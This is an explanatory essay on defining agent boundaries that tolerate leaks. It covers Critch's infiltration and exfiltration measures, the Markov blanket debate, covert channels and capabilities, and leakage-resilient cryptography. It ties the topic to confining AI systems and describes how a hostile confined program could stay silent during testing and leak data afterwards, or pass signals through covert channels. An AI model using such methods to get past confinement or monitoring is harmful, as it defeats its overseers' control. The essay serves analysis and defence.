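*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, illustrates this assumption with Alexei, who is playing a video game. He observes the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller. Emmy, in contrast, lives in the real world. She is made of the same kind of matter as her surroundings and has no screen or controller. Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Emmy embedded, and they list the lack of well-defined input and output channels as one of the main difficulties in describing them. A large enough environment may even contain a copy of Emmy, whose decisions match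 hers although she has sent it no signal.

Saying what Emmy perceives and does therefore requires finding her inputs and outputs in the physical world. Her speech is presumably an output, but it is less clear whether the heat of her skin is one.

### Critch's definition

In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, Andrew Critch (2022) defines a living system as a part of the world whose boundary approximately separates its interior from everything else. The interior and boundary together make decisions that maintain this arrangement. Critch meant the definition to cover cells, people and humanity as a whole, and hoped it would help with problems such as confining an AI system.

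Critch describes the world as a series of complete states, each of which depends only on the previous state and on chance. He divides each state into four parts:

- **V**, the viscera, is the system's interior.
- **A**, the active boundary, consists of the boundary features that the interior mainly controls. These are the system's actions.
- **P**, the passive boundary, consists of the boundary features that the environment mainly controls. These are its perceptions.
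- **E**, the environment, is everything else.

For Emmy, V might be her brain and other organs, A the position of her limbs and mouth, and P the state of her retinas and eardrums. The parts don't have to be separate regions of space, but together they must account for everything in the world exactly once.

If the boundary were perfect, the environment would affect Emmy's interior and actions only through her perceptions, and her interior would affect the environment and her perceptions only through her actions. Critch measures how far a real system departs from this:

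Infil(φ) = Agg I((Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁); Eₜ | Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ)

Exfil(φ) = Agg I((Pₜ₊₁, Eₜ₊₁); Vₜ | Aₜ, Pₜ, Eₜ)

I(X; Y | Z) is conditional mutual information, the average number of bits that X and Y reveal about each other to someone who already knows Z. The subscripts *t* and *t* + 1 mark successive time steps. φ is a probability distribution over complete histories of the world, and Agg is a rule, such as averaging, that combines the values for all the time steps into one.

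Suppose someone knows everything about Emmy's interior, actions and perceptions at one moment and predicts her interior and actions at the next. Infiltration is the extra information about her next interior and actions that they would gain from also knowing the state of the environment. For example, a cosmic ray may be about to damage one of her brain cells, or an odourless gas may be about to make her drowsy. In both cases, the environment affects her by a route other than her perceptions.

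Exfiltration is the reverse. Someone who knows everything about the environment and Emmy's boundary at one moment predicts the environment and her perceptions at the next. Exfiltration is the extra information they would gain from also knowing her interior. For example, her body may give off slightly more heat when she is anxious. The prediction includes her perceptions because her interior can also change them directly, as when nerves from the brain adjust the sensitivity of the inner ear.

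Critch calls an information boundary perfect when infiltration and exfiltration are both zero. His definition, which he sums up as an "approximate directed Markov blanket", requires only approximate separation, but he doesn't say how small the two figures have to be.

Infiltration also limits how well anyone can describe the system as making its own decisions. Critch defines a decision rule as a function that takes V, A and P and gives probabilities for the next V and A. The rule does not take the environment as an input, so it can describe the system perfectly only if infiltration is zero. One error measure Critch suggests is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average number of bits lost by using the rule's probabilities instead of the true ones. By this measure, the best possible rule's error at any step equals the infiltration at that step.

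The figures depend on which features of the boundary the modeller counts as actions and which as perceptions. When Emmy shakes hands with someone, both people control the pressure on her palm. Her interior's influence on that pressure is exfiltration if the pressure counts as a perception, but not if it counts as an action. Garrabrant, commenting on the post, thought that both sides might control some features and neither side might control others. Critch suggested using the Shapley value, a method of dividing credit among contributors, to decide which side controls each feature more.

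Sorting also determines which of Lampson's leaks the formula counts as exfiltration. If the tax service's bill is one of its actions, a message encoded in the cents of the bill does not count, because the observer in the formula already knows the actions. A message sent through the system's load does count, unless the modeller has listed the load as an action.

Critch left the length of a time step open and didn't think it crucial, but it can change the result. In a one-minute step, Emmy can think of an answer and say it aloud. The formula accounts only for what her mouth was doing at the start of the minute, so her answer counts as exfiltration. A step therefore has to be shorter than the time a thought takes to become an action and reach the environment.

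### A small leak over a million steps

Suppose a system's interior is one bit, which takes a new random value at every step, with 0 and 1 equally likely. The boundary never changes. At each step the environment receives a copy of the bit, but the copy is wrong 45% of the time.

The exfiltration per step is one bit minus the uncertainty that the errors leave:

1 − [0.45 × log₂(1/0.45) + 0.55 × log₂(1/0.55)] ≈ 0.0072 bits

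Each step leaks only a little information, but always about a new bit, so over a million steps the environment gains about 7,200 bits, enough to specify fourteen 512-bit keys.

Whether the boundary appears sound depends on Agg. Critch mentions averaging, discounted averaging (which gives later steps less weight) and taking the maximum. The table compares the average and the maximum with a simple sum for three systems that each run for a million steps.

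| What leaks | Average per step | Maximum | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new bit at every step, 45% of copies wrong | 0.0072 | 0.0072 | 7,200 |
| A 512-bit key, copied perfectly in one step | 0.0005 | 512 | 512 |
| The same bit at every step, 45% of copies wrong | 0.000001 | 0.0072 | 1 |

The system that leaks a whole key has a better boundary by the average measure than the system with the steady leak, but its boundary is about 70,000 times worse by the maximum. A discounted average could give the key almost no weight if it leaked late enough.

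In the last row, the interior keeps one bit throughout and the environment records every copy. After about 550 steps, someone who takes the majority value of the copies can guess the bit with 99% accuracy. Later copies add almost no information, so the average keeps falling towards zero even though the system's only secret has leaked. Averaging therefore suits what Carrara calls a continuous source better than a fixed secret.

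The sum is the better measure for a fixed secret, but only if the environment keeps a record. If each new copy replaced the last, the formula would count nearly the same information at every step, and the sum would exceed 7,000 bits for a one-bit secret.

### Leaking and being able to leak

Exfiltration is the information that leaks under a given distribution of histories, whereas capacity is the highest rate at which the channel could carry information. In the example, they are equal only because the interior bit is 1 exactly half the time. If it is 1 in only 1% of steps, exfiltration falls to about 0.0003 bits per step, and if it is always 0, exfiltration is zero. The physical connection and its capacity of 0.0072 bits per step are the same in all three cases.

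Low measured exfiltration is therefore poor evidence that a system is confined. A hostile service can send nothing through its covert channels during a test and start sending afterwards.

The exfiltration formula can also give a figure well above what any real observer could learn, because its observer knows the complete state of the environment. In Millen's two-state machine, the sender's flips were invisible to a receiver who didn't know what the third user was doing. If the state of the environment already determines the third user's next move, the observer in Critch's formula knows that move and can read every flip. The channel then has zero capacity for the real receiver but an exfiltration of up to one bit per step.

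Infiltration raises a similar difficulty for Elga's glass container with its speck of dust. Someone who knew the position and speed of every molecule inside could predict the container's next state slightly better by also knowing where the rock on the moon was, so infiltration is above zero even though no listener could learn anything about the rock. If continuous quantities described the world and its laws involved no chance, even the faintest influence could make infiltration infinite, because exact knowledge of the effect would reveal the cause to unlimited precision. Critch's model includes chance, which can keep infiltration finite. He also mentions that he might later use compressed versions of the variables, such as the speck's position to the nearest millimetre, in which case knowing where the moon rock was would hardly improve the prediction.

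### Which histories count

One reader on LessWrong, the forum where Critch published his definition, objected that the result depends on φ and that the modeller has no rule for choosing φ. The reader's example was Lenia, a simulated world in which smooth patterns can glide across a grid. A robust glider seems to have a boundary because it stays intact when things such as bullets come near it.

If φ includes only histories in which the glider crosses an empty world, so little happens that many arbitrary ways of dividing up the world would also show low infiltration and exfiltration. To pick out the glider, φ has to include histories in which the glider meets obstacles. But φ shouldn't give much weight to histories that start in a contrived state and dissolve into noise, because nothing in them keeps a boundary for long. Choosing between these distributions seemed subjective to the reader,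 who concluded that φ should reflect the mechanisms that exist in the world, and that a definition of boundaries should rest on interventions.

An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, whatever value it would otherwise have had. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2023) use this idea to define agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. If someone reverses a car's steering and tells the driver, the driver turns the steering wheel the other way, while the car still goes whichever way the new linkage turns it. DeepMind (2022), where several of the researchers worked, described their algorithms as a precise experimental process for assessing whether a system contains an agent.

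Interventions would also reveal the silent channel. An experimenter who sets the interior bit to 0 and 1 equally often will measure 0.0072 bits per step, even if the bit would otherwise always have been 0. The channel's capacity is the highest figure that any choice of settings gives.

The experimenter still has to decide which interventions are reasonable. Rearranging Emmy's brain cells at random would certainly affect what her body does to its surroundings, but no ordinary event would do this. The objection is right that observed histories alone can fail to reveal a channel. Interventions solve that problem, but the experimenter then has to choose experiments instead of histories.

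### The dispute over Markov blankets

Critch's phrase "directed Markov blanket" connects his definition to an older argument. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that, once known, makes the inside and the outside statistically independent. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the idea for networks of variables in which arrows run from causes to effects. The neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues later used it to describe the boundary between an organism and its environment in a theory called the free-energy principle.

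In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues argue that what they call a Pearl blanket, which is part of a scientist's model, is a different concept from a Friston blanket, which is supposed to be a real boundary in the world. They accuse other researchers of using the sound mathematics of Pearl blankets to support claims about Friston blankets.

Their main example is a simulation Friston published in 2013, in which particles drift in a fluid and affect one another over short distances. Friston recorded which particles influenced which, picked the eight most closely connected as the interior, and calculated their Markov blanket. The blanket particles formed a ring around the interior, much like a cell membrane. Bruineberg and colleagues point out that a ring is unsurprising when forces act only at short range. Friston had to choose the interior before he could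 calculate the blanket, and he counted only electrochemical influences, although there were also mechanical forces between the particles.

The choice of influences is especially important if boundaries leak. In the simulation, many pairs of particles have no electrochemical influence on each other, so a blanket can be exact. In real matter, gravity connects every pair, so someone has to decide which influences are too weak to count. According to Bruineberg and colleagues, a later version of Friston's method uses arbitrary thresholds to do this.

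They also show that a blanket can include things that plainly aren't part of an agent's boundary. When a doctor taps a patient's knee with a hammer, the tap makes neurons in the spine fire, and the leg kicks. A command from the patient's brain can make the same neurons fire. The command's Markov blanket includes its effects and the other causes of those effects, because someone who sees the neurons fire and knows there was no hammer tap can infer that the brain sent a command. The doctor's hammer is therefore part of the blanket around the patient's brain.

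Ramstead (2021), in *The empire strikes back*, replied that both kinds are Markov blankets in different mathematical settings. He compared them to the number 1, which is the same number whether or not one counts the fractions between it and 0. He also denied that the free-energy principle makes claims about where boundaries really are. He argued that all scientific models are strictly false but can be useful, and that a blanket is part of a model of an organism's boundary.

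This reply makes leaks easy to accept, since a model can leave out influences that hardly affect its predictions and still be useful. But anyone who accepts it must give up hope of using the mathematics to find where an agent ends. It also does little to help Lampson's customer, because the owner of a hostile service will look for exactly the influences that her model leaves out.

Critch's definition avoids only part of this criticism. His formulas follow influences from one moment to the next, and the modeller can assign the hammer to the environment. But the modeller has to propose V, A, P and E before the formulas can measure how well that proposal separates them.

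### Agents that move

Abram Demski (2023), in *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets*, raised a different objection, which he credited to Sam Eisenstat. In a network where each variable describes one place at one time, a modeller can draw a blanket around the places an agent will occupy if it stays still or moves predictably. But if the agent turns left when it sees a red light and right when it sees a green one, no fixed set of places and times contains the whole agent and nothing else. Waiting to see which way it goes doesn't help, because a Markov blanket is a property of the probabilities before the outcome is known.

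John Wentworth, another researcher on agency, answered that the variables don't have to be tied to places. One could be the temperature of the agent's skin, wherever the skin is. Demski then added a note to his post saying that his argument had made an unnecessary assumption, and he no longer endorses the argument. Wentworth didn't consider the problem fully solved. In a comment on *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets*, Chris Lakin's 2023 summary of Critch's definition, he called handling movement tricky.

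Demski's remaining concern was that variables such as skin temperature don't inherit causes and effects from the underlying network in any simple way, and Critch needs causes and effects to tell perceptions from actions. Demski also said that Critch perhaps shouldn't have called his boundary a Markov blanket, since a Markov blanket is exact and Critch wants approximate separation.

### Finding the boundary in data

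*Causal blankets* (Rosas, Mediano and colleagues, 2020) identified two further problems with the free-energy principle's blankets. The blanket condition compares the inside and outside at the same moment and treats them alike, so it can't show which variables are inputs and which are outputs. It also rules out old memories. If Emmy remembers a street that still exists, her brain and the street share information that her eyes and hands don't currently carry, so knowing the state of her eyes and hands doesn't make brain and street independent. Critch's formulas allow this, because the memory is already part of V when the observer makes a prediction.

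Rosas and colleagues take any system that a scientist has divided into two parts, X and Y, and use data to find the variables that connect them. They group together all pasts of X that lead to the same predictions about Y. This gives them the active variable, which contains everything about X that affects Y's future and nothing else. They find a sensory variable by doing the same in the other direction. The two variables together form a causal blanket. They proved that every two-part system has exactly one causal blanket, apart from differences in labelling.

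Because a boundary always exists, finding one doesn't show that a system is sealed. In the example of the noisy copies, the interior bit affects the environment's future, so the method makes that bit the active variable. The leak then counts as an action, so nothing bypasses the boundary. If every molecule in Emmy's body faintly influenced her surroundings, the active variable would have to include them all, leaving no interior.

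Causal blankets also don't account for correlations between the next states of X and Y that remain once their pasts are known. Rosas and colleagues suggest that systems with strong correlations of this kind may not suit a description in terms of perception and action. If the scientist can't observe the whole system, the blanket also isn't guaranteed to show what would happen under an intervention.

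More recent work treats the boundary as a matter of degree. Possati's *Markov Blanket Density and Free Energy Minimization* (2025) assigns each point in space a number from 0 to 1 that measures how nearly independent the inside and outside are, given the variables around that point.

Gunnar Zarncke (2025) states in *Unsupervised Agent Discovery* that there are no true Markov blankets, since all real boundaries leak. He therefore accepts a boundary if the mutual information remaining across it is at most a small ε. His program looks for agents in unlabelled data by grouping variables that share a lot of information and testing whether each group meets this condition. If any group fails, the program tries again with fewer, larger groups.

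Zarncke tried it on a simulation of simple agents in a shared environment. When agents interacted or used the same resources, the program soon merged them into one. It also merged agents that behaved identically, such as solar panels responding to the same sunlight. Zarncke thought both results made some sense, but the merging of interacting agents shows how strongly the method depends on ε. If ε is very small, the method treats ordinary cooperation as activity inside a single agent. A larger ε would keep the agents separate but would also allow bigger leaks through a boundary that still counts as sound.

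Zarncke adds that real boundaries need to leak, because an agent couldn't learn or communicate otherwise. This doesn't apply to Critch's definition, in which learning through perceptions and communicating through actions are not leaks.

### Leaks inwards and outwards

Critch's two formulas have the same form with inside and outside swapped, but leaks in the two directions depend on different things. Information leaks out only if something inside varies and affects the outside, and a covert message also needs a sender inside who varies it on purpose. Information leaks in only if the interior responds to something outside. There are many possible senders outside, but most of what they send has no lasting effect on the interior.

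This gives a designer more control over infiltration. An older type of logic chip, for example, treats any input below 0.8 volts as a 0. If a stray radio wave adds a hundredth of a volt to an input of 0.2 volts, the chip still reads a 0 and passes on a clean signal. If V consists of the bits in the computer's memory, infiltration from such waves is practically zero, though random noise occasionally brings a voltage so close to the threshold that a faint wave can push it across.

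The designer can choose which signals affect the chip's interior, but no such threshold protects the chip against exfiltration. Its changing voltages still produce radio waves, and the eavesdropper decides how sensitive the receiver is.

A hostile program inside weakens this advantage, because it can look for faint signals that an honest program would never notice, for instance by reading a temperature sensor. The designer then has to remove the program's means of responding, as when a system withholds real clocks from a confined program. Lampson did not need to do this for its own sake, because he wanted to stop the service from sending out the customer's data and did not mind what it received.

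Living things can't ignore everything that bypasses their senses, and they sometimes let some of it in. Critch gives the example of two single-celled organisms that open their boundaries to exchange DNA. He doesn't regard the crossing as a violation if each organism's own decision rule leads it to open up. The infiltration formula alone can't be used to distinguish this case from a violation, because DNA that enters the interior changes it either way.

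### Bits and authority

Mark Miller, a computer scientist who designs secure programming systems, points out that covert channels carry bits but not authority. A receiver may learn something through such a channel without gaining the power to do anything new.

The argument depends on capabilities, which are references that identify a resource, such as a file, and give their holder permission to use it. Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, explain how a program passes one on. To give Bob access to Carol, Alice must already hold a capability for Carol and another that lets her send messages to Bob. If no chain of capabilities connects a group of programs to Bob, they cannot give him access.

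Miller and colleagues were answering a 1984 argument that capability systems could not enforce the military rules on secrecy levels. In the argument, a public program has permission to write to a public block of memory, and it stores that permission, a capability, in the block. A secret program, which may read public data, reads the capability and uses it to write secrets to the block. The attack works only if programs can store and read capabilities as ordinary data. Most capability systems keep capabilities separate from data, so the secret program can read the public data but can't obtain the permission.

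In a mailing list message, Shapiro (2005) applied the same distinction to covert channels. He accepted that covert channels make it impossible to confine data absolutely, but maintained that a system can confine authority. A program might describe a capability to an outsider in perfect detail, but the outsider has no operation that turns the description into a working capability.

A covert signal can't give a confined program access to a file it couldn't already use, but an outsider can use the signal to control when the program uses the access it has. If the program is allowed to delete a customer's records, one bit is enough to trigger the deletion. A program that cooperates with an outsider can also receive requests through one covert channel and return the results through another, which lets the outsider use the program's authority until someone stops the program.

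The distinction also fails wherever knowing the right bits is enough to gain access. Miller and colleagues note that in some systems a capability is just a string of bits, like a password, and Shapiro acknowledged that such capabilities can leak. Encryption keys and bank card numbers can leak in the same way. A program that leaks a 512-bit key to its owner lets the owner read everything the key protects.

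Shapiro also argued that covert channels allow disclosure but not theft, because a program that holds the data has to send it. This is true of Lampson's service, but Oleksenko and colleagues found side channels that let one virtual machine read another's data without the victim's help.

In the physical world, some powers are separate from information in the way Miller describes. A message can't give Emmy a third arm, and it can move the two she has only if her interior responds. But her brain has no operating system to keep knowledge and authority apart. If she gives away the combination of a safe, anyone who learns it can open the safe.

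## Definitions of a boundary that allow for leaks

A definition that requires zero flow excludes nearly every physical system, including every cell and person. In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, Critch asked only for approximate separation, but an approximate definition still needs a rule for which leaks to allow.

Suppose Emmy is alone in a closed room. In twelve hours she has to accept or refuse an offer for her company, and a rival outside wants to know her answer now. Her body gives off about 100 watts of heat when she is calm and 105 when she is nervous, and she is nervous only if she means to refuse. Some of the extra heat reaches the outside of the wall, so some information about her answer leaks out. The table lists six ways to decide whether the room still counts as sealed.

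| Definition | The boundary is sound if | Where the link to covert or side channels comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | leaks stay below a stated rate and accuracy for a stated time | Moskowitz and Kang, on covert channels |
| Worst case | no state of the interior could send more than a stated amount | the National Computer Security Center, on covert channels |
| Observer-relative | no observer with stated means can use the leak | NSA, on radiation from cipher machines |
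| Maintenance | the system works to keep leaks small | inference; Lakin writes about living things |
| Tolerance | what leaks is too little to expose the secret | cryptographers, on side channels |
| Policy-relative | information flows only along intended paths | Lampson, on confined programs |

Zarncke has used a threshold to identify simulated agents. Apart from that work and Lakin's account, the step from machines to people and cells is an inference.

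### A limit on rate, time and accuracy

Moskowitz and Kang's small message criterion limits a leak by its length, the time it takes and its accuracy. Emmy's answer is one bit long and must stay secret for twelve hours. Suppose she tolerates a 60% chance that her rival guesses right, compared with 50% if he tossed a coin.

Suppose also that the rival measures the wall once an hour, that each reading is correct 55% of the time, and that the errors are independent. If he goes by the majority of his readings, he is right 59% of the time after five hours, 61% after seven and 63% after eleven. The room would therefore be sealed for a secret that had to last six hours, but not for Emmy's.

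The limit has to apply to what the readings reveal, not to how much data the rival collects. A camera pointed at the wall all night could record billions of bits, nearly all of them irrelevant to her answer. *Leakage-resilient Algebraic Manipulation Detection Codes with Optimal Parameters* (2025) distinguishes two models of leakage. The bounded leakage model requires the leaked data to be shorter than the secret, which real side channels rarely satisfy. The noisy leakage model allows any amount of data as long as the secret remains hard to guess, as measured by its min-entropy. This is log₂(1/*g*) if the best guess is right with probability *g*. Emmy's answer has a min-entropy of 1 bit before the rival measures anything, and her limit of 60% would leave it with 0.74 bits.

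Emmy can choose 60% because she knows what she stands to lose. A cell can't choose a number, so a biologist has to choose one. Two biologists who chose different numbers could disagree about whether the cell has a boundary, even if they agreed on every fact about the cell.

For leaks that damage a cell, the cell's capacity for repair may determine how much leakage a definition should allow. Cells constantly repair their DNA. If stray radiation causes less damage than a cell can repair, the cell carries on as before, and a biologist can find this limit by experiment. It is harder to set a limit for outward leaks, because a cell may lose nothing when information about it escapes.

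The biologist also cannot avoid the choice by forbidding every influence. *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* proposes defining an agent's safety as the preservation of its membrane. A commenter on the post considered someone who counts her entire state as her membrane. Other people would then have to pierce it all the time, and the concept would be useless.

### The worst that could leak

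A threshold on observed flow doesn't cover a channel that nobody has used yet. The worst-case definition limits the channel's capacity under interventions, which is the most that could leak if someone could set the interior to any state. This is much stricter for Emmy, because she could send a 1 by exercising for an hour, raising her heat output to 500 watts, and a 0 by sitting still for an hour. This capacity counts under the definition even though she has no wish to signal to her rival.

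An experimenter could put volunteers in the room, ask them to signal through the wall and count the bits that arrive. But this would give only a lower limit on how much can leak, as Hu's test of fuzzy time did.

Physics gives an upper limit, but it is often too high to be useful. A bit needs a minimum amount of energy to get through thermal noise, so an extra 400 watts could in principle carry about 10²³ bits per second. The wall sets a far lower limit. If it smooths out any change that lasts less than an hour, and the rival can distinguish 16 temperatures, he receives at most four bits an hour. This assumes that the heat has no quicker way out, such as a gap under the door.

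An experimenter can measure capacity directly only in a simple system, such as the one that sends out noisy copies of a single bit. Emmy's brain is too complex for this because nobody could put it into every possible state.

This doesn't defeat the definition, which requires only an upper limit below the amount of leakage that someone is willing to tolerate, not an exact figure. Buckley and colleagues' theorem about seL4 gives a limit of zero without any measurement. The limit is only as reliable as the model it comes from, and someone still has to decide which interventions count. For example, the wall offers very little protection if the experimenter is allowed to hand Emmy a hammer.

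### What an observer can detect

The estimate of four bits an hour depended partly on the rival's thermometer. An observer-relative definition makes this dependence explicit. Under it, the room is sealed if nobody with specified instruments and computing power can use what leaks. The US government defines the control zone around its equipment in a similar way.

In a small room with 40 square metres of outer wall, Emmy's extra five watts would warm the outside surface by roughly a hundredth of a degree. The rival can't feel that with his hand or detect it with an ordinary thermal camera, which distinguishes differences of about a twentieth of a degree. A good laboratory thermometer can detect a difference of a thousandth of a degree, so against a rival who has one, the room is sealed only if wind and sunshine disturb the wall's temperature enough to hide the signal.

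What an observer can learn from a leak also depends on computing power. Suppose Emmy sends her lawyer a long letter encrypted with a 128-bit key. Only one key is likely to turn the encrypted text into a sensible letter, so by the measure of mutual information, almost all of the letter has leaked. But a rival who tried a billion keys a second would need about 10²² years to try them all. The letter stays secret unless he finds a faster method.

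Cryptographers often make this kind of assumption. *Robust and leakage-resilient device-independent oblivious transfer in MiniQCrypt* (2026) analyses a protocol in which one party obtains one of another party's messages without revealing which one it chose. A hostile vendor may supply all the equipment, but the security proof assumes the vendor can perform only calculations that a quantum computer could finish in a feasible time.

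One obvious problem with this definition is that the boundary depends on the rival's instruments. If he buys a laboratory thermometer, Emmy loses her boundary, and if the thermometer breaks, she regains it, although nothing about her or the room has changed. This is acceptable in a definition of confinement, because Emmy wants to know whether her rival can learn her answer. It would be odd in a definition of an agent, because whether Emmy counted as one would depend on which instruments were for sale.

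Readers of Lakin's posts disagreed about how far this makes boundaries subjective. One commenter on *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* described the line between an agent and its environment as one people draw in the sand, and someone replied that it wasn't straightforwardly subjective. A commenter on the post about safety no longer wanted to treat the piercing of a membrane as necessarily objective, since it isn't visible from every perspective, but still thought people could prevent it.

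An observer-relative boundary need not be subjective. Whether a particular thermometer can detect a particular change in the wall is a fact about the thermometer and the wall. Elga's argument that nobody could read the moon rock's position from a speck of dust is also about what creatures like us can measure, and experiments can settle disagreements about it. The facts about Emmy do not determine which observer to choose. If a theorist avoids choosing by allowing every observer that physics permits, the definition becomes the worst-case one again.

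### A boundary that a system maintains

In *Agent membranes and causal distance*, Lakin (2024) defined membranes as things that "maintain themselves despite environmental perturbation". On this account, the amount that leaks matters less than how the system responds. A bacterium controls what enters and leaves through channels in its membrane, a nation defends its borders, and a person selects which information to take in.

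Lakin describes this as keeping causal distance from threats. Physical distance is one way to do so, since it is hard to shoot someone a thousand miles away. A membrane provides causal distance when the threat is close. In the earlier post, Lakin accepted that real boundaries leak, citing airborne viruses and brain waves that spread into the surroundings. But people try to reduce these leaks, for instance by taking evasive action if they think someone can predict them too well.

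By this definition, Emmy has a boundary at her skin, which heals when she cuts it. If she locks the door and draws the curtains, she extends her boundary to the walls of the room. A sealed rock has no boundary because it does nothing to stay sealed, and if someone chips it, it stays chipped. Something can therefore be isolated without having a boundary. Elga's rock is isolated enough for people to predict its behaviour, but nothing in it responds to a threat.

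A bacterial spore is a harder case. It can lie dormant for years inside a tough coat, doing almost no work, yet few biologists would say it has lost its boundary. A defender of Lakin's account can point out that a living cell built the coat and that the spore resumes its repairs when it germinates. The definition then depends on the spore's past and future as well as what it is doing now.

Heat is a more serious problem. Stephen Fowler, commenting on Lakin's post, doubted that an agent embedded in the physical world could "de-embed" itself, as Lakin had put it, and pointed out that agents have to get rid of waste heat and excess entropy. When Emmy is hot, she sweats and more blood flows to her skin. Both responses release more heat from her body, which strengthens the signal her rival measures.

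Lakin replied that de-embedding means making the membrane as strong as possible or, more technically, minimizing infiltration in response to potential threats. Letting heat out doesn't conflict with this, because infiltration covers only influences that come in. In a footnote to the post, Lakin says that exfiltration may be worth tracking too, but that this needs more thought. The definition is therefore better suited to protecting an agent from its environment than to Lampson's problem, where the danger is what gets out.

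Covert channels, which Lakin doesn't discuss, raise a further objection. A system can work only against leaks that it, or the natural selection that shaped it, has been able to detect. Emmy draws the curtains because she knows that people can see through windows. If she doesn't know that people outside can measure the temperature of her walls, she does nothing to hide her heat. Lakin suggests that a computer system is secure to the extent that it verifies the information it receives and signs the information it sends. But Lampson's service could sign every message correctly and still leak data through their timing.

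One reply is that a single measure can maintain a boundary against many leaks. Emmy could move to a remote house, which would weaken her heat, voice and radio signals before they reached anyone, whether or not she knew about each of them. The military's control zones worked the same way, by keeping everyone at a distance from machines whose leaks engineers had not fully catalogued.

### Leaks that a secret can survive

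Cryptographers have studied how to store a secret so that it stays safe even if part of what is stored leaks. Suppose Emmy leaves her answer, 1 to accept or 0 to refuse, with three friends, each alone in a room. She gives two of them random numbers from 0 to 10 and chooses the third number so that the sum of all three leaves her answer as the remainder when divided by 11. The three friends can recover the answer together, but any two of them together know nothing about it, because the missing number could be anything from 0 to 10.

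Now suppose every room leaks one bit, which tells the rival whether the number inside is odd or even. He adds up the bits and guesses that Emmy will accept if the total is odd. In both rows of the table, her answer is 1.

| Friends' numbers | Total | Multiples of 11 subtracted | Rival's guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 9, 10 | 23 | 2 | 1 (right) |
| 2, 3, 7 | 12 | 1 | 0 (wrong) |

Because 11 is odd, each subtraction switches the total between odd and even, and the rival doesn't know how many subtractions there were. *Partial Derandomization for Leakage-Resilient Shamir's Secret Sharing over Composite Order Fields* (Venkitesh, 2026) gives the advantage of this attack as (2/π)^*n* for *n* friends and any prime number in place of 11. The advantage is the difference between how often the rival guesses "accept" when Emmy means to accept and when she means to refuse.

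| Number of friends | Rival's advantage |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 0.011 |
| 20 | 0.00012 |
| 50 | 0.00000000016 |

The result depends on the arithmetic. Computers often store numbers in binary and add them digit by digit without carrying. The last digits of the friends' numbers then add up to the last digit of the secret, so the same leak reveals Emmy's answer with certainty, however many friends she has.

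In this scheme, if one friend is missing, the others can't recover the answer. Shamir's secret sharing, the most widely used scheme, lets any *k* of the *n* friends recover it. If *k* is 2, Emmy picks a random slope and gives the friend in room *x* her answer plus *x* times the slope, again keeping only the remainder after dividing by 11. Two points determine the line and therefore the answer, but one point fits every possible answer equally well. For larger *k*, she uses a curve with more random coefficients.

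A low *k* is convenient but leaves less randomness to hide the leaks. Cryptographers have therefore asked how low *k* can be if the rival gets the answer to one yes-or-no question of their choice about each share. Nguyen (2026) reports in *Local Leakage Resilience of Shamir Secret Sharing* that researchers proved in 2018 that the secret stays safe if recovering it takes at least 90.7% of the friends, and that later work reduced this to 66.8%. In October 2026 Nguyen, and independently Sun and Wootters, proved that slightly less than half is enough. A month later, *An Explicit Below Half Threshold Bound for the Local Leakage Resilience* (Zhang, Wang and Kong, 2026) reduced the figure to 48.9%. The researchers who began this work conjectured that any fixed fraction is enough, but nobody has proved it even for a third.

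"Safe" here means that the rival's leaked bits have almost the same probabilities whatever the secret is, and that the remaining difference shrinks exponentially as the number of friends, *n*, grows. The theorems apply only when *n* is large enough, so they guarantee nothing for ten friends. Nguyen also proved that if recovering the secret takes more than half the friends by some fixed margin δ, the secret can stay safe when (δ/24) log₂ *n* bits, rounded down, leak from each share. Even with the largest possible margin, Emmy would need more than 280 trillion friends to tolerate a leak of one bit per share. The result is useful to theorists because it shows how tolerance grows with *n*, but no one could use the figure to design a real system.

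An adversary chooses the leaks that reveal the most, whereas leaks through an ordinary wall are accidental. Nguyen proved that Shamir's secret-sharing scheme stays secure against nearly all possible leaks, including ones that reveal a constant proportion of each share's digits. This doesn't show that accidental leaks are harmless, because "nearly all" is measured over every conceivable rule for turning shares into leaked bits, and most such rules follow no pattern. Physical leaks are much more regular. For instance, a wall's temperature may rise steadily with the amount of work going on behind it.

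Venkitesh's own, more surprising result is that, for suitable arithmetic and carefully chosen room numbers, the rival can read one digit of every friend's share and still learn exactly nothing about Emmy's answer, even though every room leaks. So even if no physical wall is perfectly sealed, it doesn't follow that every secret behind a wall gets out.

These proofs require the leaks to be local, meaning that each leaked bit depends on only one share. They also limit the total leak, not its rate. A number from 0 to 10 contains about 3.5 bits, so a room that leaked a new bit every hour would reveal its number in four hours. The friends could prevent this by regularly adding fresh random numbers that sum to zero, which changes every share but not the secret. This kind of tolerance protects information that someone has deliberately spread out. But nobody has encoded the thoughts in Emmy's head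 this way, and a rival who can detect her mood doesn't need to combine signals from several rooms. She could get a similar benefit more simply by not deciding until the morning.

### Quantum devices that may leak

Device-independent cryptography provides a second example of proofs that hold despite a bounded leak. Two users, called Alice and Bob, want to create a secret key with quantum devices they don't trust. In each round, each of them gives a device a random input bit and gets back an output bit. In the most common test, the outputs should match unless both inputs were 1, in which case they should differ.

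Devices that follow a plan agreed beforehand, without communicating, pass at most 75% of the time. Devices that share entangled particles can pass about 85% of the time. A score above 75% therefore shows that the answers weren't all fixed in advance, so no eavesdropper can hold a complete copy of them. Alice and Bob can then turn their answers into a key without knowing how the devices work.

This reasoning fails if the devices leak freely. They could send each other the questions and pass every round by following a plan, or send all their answers to the eavesdropper. The usual proofs therefore assume that the devices leak nothing. Tan (2023), in *Robustness of implemented device-independent protocols against constrained leakage*, considered this unrealistic and allowed a small leak in every round. In Tan's model, a measurement of whatever leaks would find nothing with probability at least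 1 − δ.

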